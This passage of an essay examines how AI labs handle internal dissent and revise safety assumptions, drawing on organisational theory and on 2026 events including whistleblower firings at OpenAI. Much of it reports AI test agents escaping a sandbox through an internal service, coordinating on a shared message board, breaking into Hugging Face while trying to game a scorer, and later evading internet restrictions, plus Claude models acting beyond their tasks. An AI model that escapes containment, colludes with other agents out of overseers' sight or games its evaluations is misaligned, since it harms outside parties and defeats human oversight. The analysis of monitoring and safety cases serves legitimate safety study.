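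Achiam replied to Robinson that the practices of a year earlier were no longer enough. thezvi calls Achiam an OpenAI employee, but Gizmodo had already reported his resignation, so this is a former insider's view. Robinson likewise said the need for outside safety expertise was new, because systems had become much more dangerous within six months. thezvi disagreed, arguing that labs should have prepared for such systems before building them.

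The disagreement is partly about whether OpenAI's assumption was correct until recently or had been wrong for years without serious consequences. The absence of earlier disasters can't settle this, just as 20 clean launches provide little evidence about whether a risk is large or small. If Achiam is right that a precaution can become inadequate within a year, labs need to check before each new model whether their precautions still work. Otherwise they may discover that a precaution is inadequate only when it fails.

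## How dissent inside a lab does or does not change the shared view

A lab can learn that a precaution is inadequate before it fails, because someone on the staff may already doubt it. Whether the doubt changes anything depends partly on whether that person voices it, and to whom. An internal objection reaches colleagues or managers who could act on it, while public protest, such as an open letter, also reaches journalists, legislators and customers. Someone who resigns stops contributing to the work, but may not say why.

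March's code learning rate omits the difficulty of getting people to speak, because his simulation uses members' beliefs directly, whereas a real lab can learn only what its staff are willing to say.

Even when staff do speak up, a lab can change what it does without revising the shared view. For example, it might delay a release only to keep good researchers from quitting. A protest may also change neither the view nor the lab's actions, but still show everyone how many people disagree.

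### Why people keep their doubts to themselves

Management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that when most employees withhold their concerns, the cause is largely the organisation rather than individual timidity. Some managers fear criticism and believe that they know best, that employees are self-interested and that agreement is healthy. These managers tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to report problems. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is futile or dangerous. The managers then hear few objections, which they can mistake for agreement.

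In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, who were not chosen for any connection with AI. Eighty-five percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively.

Even when a lab doesn't punish its critics, it can discourage them from speaking up by not acting on their concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

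The lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times*, so it is third-hand. If it is accurate, the executives responded to a safety warning by citing the schedule. The employees' objection didn't change the lab's conduct, whatever the executives believed about the monitoring, and colleagues who heard about it had less reason to raise later objections.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for what people do when social pressure leads them to misrepresent what they want or think. An employee who does this goes further than keeping quiet about her doubts and says she is confident in a safeguard that she distrusts. Her colleagues can't tell that she is pretending, so each doubter may think she is the only one.

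Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly alleges in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* that many of the field's executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Nobody outside those conversations can check this. People also exaggerate among friends, so what they say in private isn't always more sincere.

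### How one more voice can start a protest

Kuran explained sudden revolutions by supposing that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before she does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had published a similar model in 1978.

Suppose that all ten members of a safety team privately doubt their lab's monitoring. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once they have heard two people. Six more will speak after hearing between three and eight people, with a different number for each. The tenth will never speak. The first critic complains, but nobody else will speak after hearing only one person, so a manager sees one unhappy employee and nine who seem satisfied.

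If someone from another team then resigns and makes the same complaint in public, the team has heard two people object. That is enough for the two people with a threshold of two to speak up, and their objections lead others to do the same.

| Stage | Voices without the resignation | Voices with the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 |
| After one round | 1 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 6 |
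| After three rounds | 1 | 8 |
| After four rounds | 1 | 10 |

The ten people who speak up at the end are the person who resigned and nine of the ten team members. Each person's private opinion is the same in both columns. The resignation changed only what people were willing to say, but a manager who had taken the earlier silence as agreement would think the whole team had changed its mind at once.

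A cascade can also make a doubt look more common than it is. Suppose instead that only four of the ten distrust the monitoring. The others have no firm view, but don't want to look indifferent to safety once most of their colleagues have spoken. If their thresholds are the same as before, nine people will still speak after the resignation, but some will be pretending to doubt. A manager who counted nine independent judgements would overestimate the evidence against the monitoring.

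After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Four people known for their concern about safety, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed, and all four had left by the following May. Many signatories no doubt wanted Altman back, but staff also had a financial interest in the company's survival, and it is hard to refuse to sign a letter that nearly all of one's colleagues have signed, so the total doesn't show how many would have signed if their colleagues hadn't.

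### The February resignations and the July letter

Two researchers resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. Scripps News reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its exploration of advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided medical fears and relationship problems to the chatbot, and that an advertising business built on those conversations would have reasons to manipulate users. OpenAI had said earlier that it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue, and did not respond to Scripps News's request for comment.

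Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to ensure the organisation's principles guided its actions. In Argyris and Schön's terms, he was describing a gap between an espoused theory and a theory-in-use.

Hitzig objected to a business plan and Sharma to something much broader, so their departures did not express the same complaint. Neither company has shown any public sign of changing a belief or a policy in response, though outsiders did learn that two more people inside the labs were unhappy with them.

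The July "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which had over 1,100 signatories at launch, showed much wider concern. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the statement argued that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to address new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. It also warned that competition made it hard for any company to do this alone.

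The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her own chief scientist has signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that the worry was respectable inside the labs, but weaker evidence that staff were defying anyone. Its wording was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about whether to slow down now. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, describes what is apparently the same letter as a call for an international effort to slow AI development, though some signatories may have meant only to keep that option open.

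*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by three former OpenAI researchers (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), gives the number of signatories from the company as 394. That is about 9% of the roughly 4,500 people OpenAI employed in March, or less if the company had grown by the time they signed. The rest may have disagreed, thought the letter too weak, never seen it or kept quiet.

### Coxon's resignation

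Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and not on a safety team. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon said their safety work couldn't withstand the pressure on it, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

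The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns.

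Hubinger's post made the opinions inside Anthropic more visible, but it doesn't show that the company had revised a belief. Anthropic had warned about catastrophic risk since its early years, and Amodei had signed the July statement two months before. Coxon rejected a different assumption, that a careful company does more good by building dangerous systems than by stopping. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and stayed. A lab can discuss a frightening estimate openly while the assumption it acts on goes unchallenged.

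thezvi credits Coxon with providing the tipping point for a "preference cascade". Some of the evidence fits the threshold model. Coxon said that people had voiced the same fears in private, and colleagues spoke publicly within a day or so of his resignation. However, new evidence had arrived at almost the same time. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI, had published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which Coxon told the *Journal* had shocked him. Some people who spoke in September may have held the view for years, while others may have formed it that month.

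The resignation came shortly before Amodei and Altman called for slower development, a public change at the top of the industry. But Amodei's earlier signature shows that he did not get the idea from Coxon.

### When staff pressure changes policy

There is better evidence that dissent changed OpenAI's conduct towards lawmakers. Curi reports that researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

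The researchers have unusual bargaining power, because few people can do their jobs and rivals will pay them enormous sums. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. OpenAI's spokesperson said instead that the company debates these matters internally but ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology.

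OpenAI's leaders may have revised a belief because of evidence, as the spokesperson's account implies, or made a concession to keep their staff, as the researchers' account suggests. They could withdraw such a concession when those staff become easier to replace. Political changes could also explain the shift, since sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it.

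Anthropic is a clearer case of a lab changing its wording without evidently changing its beliefs. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that the company had circulated privately. The draft would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have overridden much state law. After heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the language on state law. Wiblin objects that the promised changes still wouldn't let states stop a dangerous training run. He openly advocates pressure on the labs, but grants that Anthropic had reason to fear giving broad discretion to an administration hostile to it.

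### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

All three had worked to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but newer designs might hide more of it. The *Journal* reports that Balesni sent a proposal against such designs to an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written their own version, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

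In September a news site published details of a technique that OpenAI's Astra model supposedly used, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Investigators asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

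OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gives no details, saying that employment matters are private. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

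The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He writes in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

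Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without the evidence OpenAI has withheld. A company may have a good reason to dismiss someone who also happens to be a critic, and publishing that reason may be legally unwise. But fair and unfair dismissals have the same effect on other staff. In the ten-person example, suppose a dismissal nobody understands raises everyone's threshold by one. The outsider resigns and the first critic joins her, but the next two people now need to hear three voices and have heard only two. The protest stops there, although all ten still distrust the monitoring.

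Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now a reason for dismissal, their former coworkers must guess where the line is. Korbak told the *Journal* that some of them were afraid to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from a party to the dispute, though it is what Morrison and Milliken's theory would predict. In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers, one from its Superalignment team, over alleged leaks, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

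OpenAI's leaders said publicly that they agreed with the three about monitorability, and Pachocki had already warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers reply that OpenAI released Astra two days after that warning, and that the company's own documentation describes the model as harder to monitor. If so, OpenAI already accepted that monitorability matters, and the researchers needed to persuade it to give something up for it.

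### What has followed since October

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the sort of access employees have. They feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The agreements allow a good deal of scrutiny. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its two public reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

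The limits on assessors matter most for dissent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

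An employee with a private doubt would have to identify herself to the company before she could discuss it properly with outside assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders find their blind spots by interviewing staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really going on.

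The programme is a real change in conduct, and the three researchers had asked for something like it. Their objections can't be the only cause, since Altman made the promise after the Hugging Face attack and before the dismissals. A company might invite assessors because it expects to pass, so the programme doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders doubt their own safety judgements more than they did.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

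A lab that doesn't want to depend on brave employees could appoint someone to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups in which a member was assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had considered the alternative.

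These experiments used short discussions among people whose careers were not at stake. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk offers more favorable evidence for devil's advocates, finding that they led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. An assigned critic may be better than none, but a poor substitute for someone who believes the objection.

A lab's red team is assigned to act as a critic. Whether its members sincerely disagree hardly matters when they break a safeguard, because a working attack is evidence whoever finds it. Sincerity probably matters more for judgements that no quick test can settle, such as whether to develop a model whose reasoning people can't read. METR hired Greenblatt, a sincere critic who had publicly called for an inquiry, to help analyse the logs in its Hugging Face investigation.

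### Reporting channels and legal protection

Sincere critics need some assurance that speaking out won't ruin them. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to promise not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from these terms. The public resignations of 2026 suggest that former employees can now criticise the labs in general terms, but they still have to keep technical secrets.

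California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes it easier for people who stay at a lab to raise concerns. It requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to inform senior officers and directors of the reports. Developers must also send monthly updates to the person who reported the concern, which addresses the worry that reporting is futile. The law reduces the fear of speaking up by forbidding retaliation against those staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company.

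Neither protection covers most conversations with outside researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explains in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks the state probably shouldn't protect the latter, because labs have legitimate secrets and a leaked model design could help a less careful competitor. Koch and his co-authors reply that without outside scrutiny a company shares only what it wants to. They point out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

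Clear rules could partly address both concerns. According to the *Journal*, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's staff access similar to that of employees and directs Anthropic's staff to share information with them, except in listed categories such as model architectures. Employees can then know before a conversation what they may say. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is also clear, but it restricts who may speak as well as what they may reveal.

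There are no public figures on how many safety concerns staff have raised through the labs' internal channels, or how many of those led to a new test, a delayed release or a rewritten rule. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Staff can learn from a published policy where to take a concern, but not whether anyone has ever changed a decision because of one.

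## What incidents and fast technical change do to assumptions

A safety assumption can be true when a lab adopts it and become false later, because the models keep changing. The same restriction that contained last year's model may fail to contain this year's. Staff may discover this through testing or through an accident.

### When the facts change

March called this kind of change turbulence. He added it to his simulation by giving each fact a small chance of reversing in every period, which made correct beliefs about it wrong and wrong ones correct. In the version he followed for about 100 periods, that chance was 2% and both learning rates were 0.5.

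When nobody left the organisation, the code grew more accurate at first and then got worse until it was no better than guessing. Members had come to agree with the code about everything, so their beliefs no longer changed it. If a fact reversed after that, everyone was wrong about it in the same way, and nothing in the model could correct them.

The model's rules determine how quickly a fixed set of beliefs goes out of date. If a fact has a 2% chance of reversing in each period, the chance that it still has its original value after *t* periods is ½ + ½ × 0.96^*t*. A code that had 90% of the facts right when it stopped changing would have 70% right after 17 periods and 60% after 34.

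Turnover prevented the collapse. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout, because some of the recruits' random beliefs matched the new facts. An outdated code is also easier for a recruit to improve. If the code is right about 15 of 30 facts, a recruit has about a 1 in 50 chance of being right about more of them, but if it is right about 20, she has almost no chance.

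People who stay while others come and go benefit most, because they have time to absorb the organization's improved shared beliefs. March therefore expected members to seek job security for themselves but oppose it for everyone else.

The facts in March's simulation reverse independently, but a new AI model can change many facts at once. Labs can also run tests, which the simulated organisation cannot. The result therefore applies best to beliefs that a lab checked once and then stopped checking.

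### The best rate of turnover in a changing world

Jo found an exact formula for the best rate of turnover in a very small case, with one fact, one member and a code. In each period there is a probability *v* that reality is redrawn at random, which leaves the fact unchanged half the time. When both learning rates are 0.5, the turnover rate that makes the member most accurate in the long run is:

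*u*\* = [*v*² + 3*v* − √(2*v*(*v* + 3)(3*v* + 1))] / (*v*² − 3*v* − 2)

This table gives the results for two levels of turbulence, with accuracy worked out from Jo's solution.

| Chance of a redraw per period | Best turnover per period | Accuracy at that turnover | Accuracy with no turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 56% | 50% |

When turbulence increases tenfold, the best rate of turnover only about doubles, because replacing the member also discards what she has learned. Even at the best rate, she is right only slightly more often than if she guessed when the world changes quickly.

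These figures are not staffing advice, because a period has no fixed length, the replacement's belief is as likely to be wrong as right, and the formula maximises the member's accuracy rather than the code's. A lab can also keep up with change more cheaply by repeating its tests than by replacing staff.

### Two predictions about organisations under threat

Researchers disagree about how organisations respond when a test or accident reveals a problem. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that threats make organisations rigid. Leaders consult fewer sources, take more control and rely on familiar responses. This can work well against a familiar threat, but it is dangerous when the situation has changed and the old responses no longer suit it.

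Richard Cyert and James March had made a more hopeful prediction in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. In their theory, managers look for alternatives when the best option they know of falls short of a target, such as a level of profit, and search less when results are above it. An accident should therefore make a lab more willing to consider new ideas.

One way to tell which prediction was right after an accident is to check whether decision-makers consult more people than before, including outsiders, and consider methods the organisation has never used. Counting new rules would not show this, because both rigid and searching organisations may write them. The type of threat may also matter, since managers who miss a target may look for alternatives, while those who fear for the company's survival may fall back on habit.

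Cyert and March also expected people to search first near the visible symptom and near their current practice. A narrow repair right after an accident therefore fits either theory. The predictions differ more clearly if the repair fails, because managers who are searching should then look further from the symptom and from current practice, while managers who have become rigid should try much the same thing again.

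### Learning from failure and forgetting it

In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined organisations that launch rockets into orbit. Orbital launches suit this research because it is usually obvious whether one has failed. Madsen and Desai compared how each organisation's past successes and past failures affected its later launches, and found that organisations learned more from failures. Liu and Triantis report in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* that knowledge gained from failure also faded more slowly than knowledge gained from success.

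In 2015 Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler described a less encouraging pattern in the pharmaceutical industry. Companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error, but their attention faded as they returned to other goals such as innovation. The next serious error started the cycle again. The two findings are compatible, because a company can remember what went wrong in one accident while gradually putting less effort into finding new dangers.

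Liu and Triantis built a simulation of this cycle. In it, an error raises an organisation's attention to safety, which then drains away at a rate proportional to how much is left. Safety knowledge follows attention after a delay. The probability of another error is:

*P* = *γ*[1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*K* − *χ*)))]

Here *K* is the organisation's safety knowledge, *χ* is a safety threshold, *γ* is the highest possible probability of an error, and *a* controls how sharply the probability changes near the threshold. At the threshold, the probability is half of *γ*. If attention takes an average of 12 months to fade, about half of it is gone after eight months and 86% after two years, unless another error restores it.

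In Liu and Triantis's simulation, organisations that emphasised safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. A lab that prevents accidents may similarly find it harder to remember why its precautions matter. The study used no new data, so it shows how such a cycle could work but not how long it lasts in any industry.

Rocket companies can notice their failures more easily than AI labs can, because a lost rocket is hard to miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its agents were responsible.

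### What OpenAI had assumed about its test agents

The agents were AI models that used software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and had turned off safeguards it uses for customers to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox that was supposed to contain them.

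Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access. But agents in the sandbox could fetch software from an internal service that could reach the internet for limited purposes. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had balanced security against usefulness according to its "understanding of the threat at the time".

OpenAI also had AI monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Its conduct suggests it expected the sandbox to make the other safeguards unnecessary. That expectation may have been reasonable for earlier models, which were worse at escaping a sandbox.

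### The warnings before the attack

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and started using the service as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it. OpenAI says an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, which were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the access the agents had gained and blocked the routes it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

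Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different problems. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy. But the staff who responded on 27 June had seen the board and judged that the test could continue. They underestimated the evidence, much as people do with near misses.

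In March's terms, some members of OpenAI had knowledge that was missing from its organisational code. In the simulation, better-informed members influence the code automatically, and the more of them agree, the more likely it is to change. At OpenAI, their knowledge had to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests, and that person had to recognise that the agents' behaviour was more than a technical fault.

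The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the breach on 20 July.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These previously unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to break the rules.

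Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to probe the computer systems had become more common as the run went on, and that some had earned the model a reward. OpenAI also calculated that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on their search for answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but it did not, so most of their effort could not have improved their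 scores.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. METR also relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, and said these tools were often unreliable.

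OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, used the same phrase and added that it might be the last one people get.

### Pauses, restarts and a second escape

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

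The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another agent evaded internet restrictions during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, counts this as OpenAI's second training pause in three months.

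The September escape is evidence that the summer's repairs were incomplete. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had learned nothing, because questioning a chatbot is far less serious than attacking a company. A lab that watches its agents more closely will also find more incidents, so disclosures could rise even as security improves.

OpenAI's response fits both theories of organisations under threat. In early July the problem looked familiar, and staff responded in the usual way, repairing the failed service and resuming the tests within days. After the breach became public, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and halted work it wanted to do. Cyert and March would expect this wider search once a nearby solution had failed.

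However, OpenAI also centralised its incident response, and in October it dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of information. Staw and his colleagues would expect tighter control and narrower communication after a threat. But centralising the response may have been the right fix, because the earlier warnings had reached people who couldn't or didn't act on them.

### Anthropic's incidents

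On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as OpenAI's had been. They reached the internet because someone had misconfigured another company's test environment.

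OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on isolation to make it safe to switch off other safeguards. Anthropic also relied on an outside firm to set up the isolation correctly. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, while Anthropic's agents did not have to because theirs was already open.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so isolation had not failed. The mistaken assumption was that the model would keep to its task, so a better sandbox would not have corrected it.

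Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the changes Anthropic announced on 31 August, including better containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and changes to the models themselves. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It said it was planning an independent review with METR, whereas OpenAI had already published one.

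The changes to the models matter because they address the case in which the model had permission to use the internet, while the rules for outside testers address only the misconfiguration. Neither set of changes shows what Anthropic's staff believed before the incidents, or whether they would have looked for such problems if OpenAI's had not become public first. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one lab's accident may lead another to search its own records.

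Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded from the incidents that the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they actually use their models. A lab may test a model with all its safeguards on but run it internally for months with some of them off. Even an accurate evaluation would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it is least restricted.

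### Repairing a safeguard or revising an assumption

Chris Argyris distinguished two ways people learn from errors. In single-loop learning, they correct the error but keep the beliefs and goals behind their actions. In double-loop learning, they also reconsider those beliefs and goals. His example of single-loop learning was a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room is too cold. Asking whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature would be double-loop learning.

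OpenAI's repair of its software service in early July was single-loop learning. Staff closed the routes they had found and restarted the tests, still assuming that the sandbox would contain the agents. The changes OpenAI announced in August went further. The assumptions in this table are inferences from OpenAI's actions and reports.

| Apparent assumption before July | What contradicted it | OpenAI's position in August |
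|---|---|---|
| A sandbox that passes its tests will contain the agents | Agents reached the internet in May, and again after repairs in July | Nobody should assume that any single control is fully robust |
| Agents without a communication tool will work alone | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | Training should teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Isolated tests don't need monitors that read the models' reasoning | No such monitor was running during the attack | Monitors must cover all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
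| Staff can decide case by case whether a warning is serious | Nobody stopped the tests after the June alert | Responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes |

The first change most clearly shows a revised assumption. OpenAI no longer considers verifying security once to be enough, and it now wants a design that allows for an agent having already taken over part of the system. It accepted research delays to make these changes, which is better evidence of what it believes than a statement alone. The last change also reverses the burden of proof that worried Barkett and colleagues, because a serious alert now leads to a pause unless staff can show that it is false.

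Other beliefs changed less. In the technical report, OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". In a blog post published the same day, it treated the incident as evidence of what capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they support different responses. OpenAI can mostly repair the conditions that combined to cause the incident if it was an outlier, but has to expect failures it has not thought of if the incident was typical of what is coming.

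OpenAI also kept assuming that it could build more capable models while it improved its safeguards. It said it would pace their development when necessary, and its two pauses support that. But it treated a pause as time for safeguards to catch up, and restarted its largest training run within weeks. The assumption may be correct, but the incident was a chance to reconsider it, and nothing OpenAI published in August suggests that it did.

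The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to find out whether a particular training run taught a model to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR could not do this for OpenAI in August because OpenAI's fixes were outside the scope of its investigation.

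### Writing the assumptions down

Labs could also look for false assumptions before an accident. One method is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the development and deployment of AI, so a lab could require a safety case before training a model as well as before releasing it.

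A safety case for OpenAI's July tests might have started with the claim that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. That claim would have depended on a second, that the agents could not reach the internet, which would have depended on a third, that they could not misuse the one service with internet access. The evidence for the third claim would have been the sandbox's earlier tests. A reviewer could then have asked whether those tests had included agents as capable as the new ones. She could also have asked what would happen if the third claim were false, and found that the agents would not be monitored.

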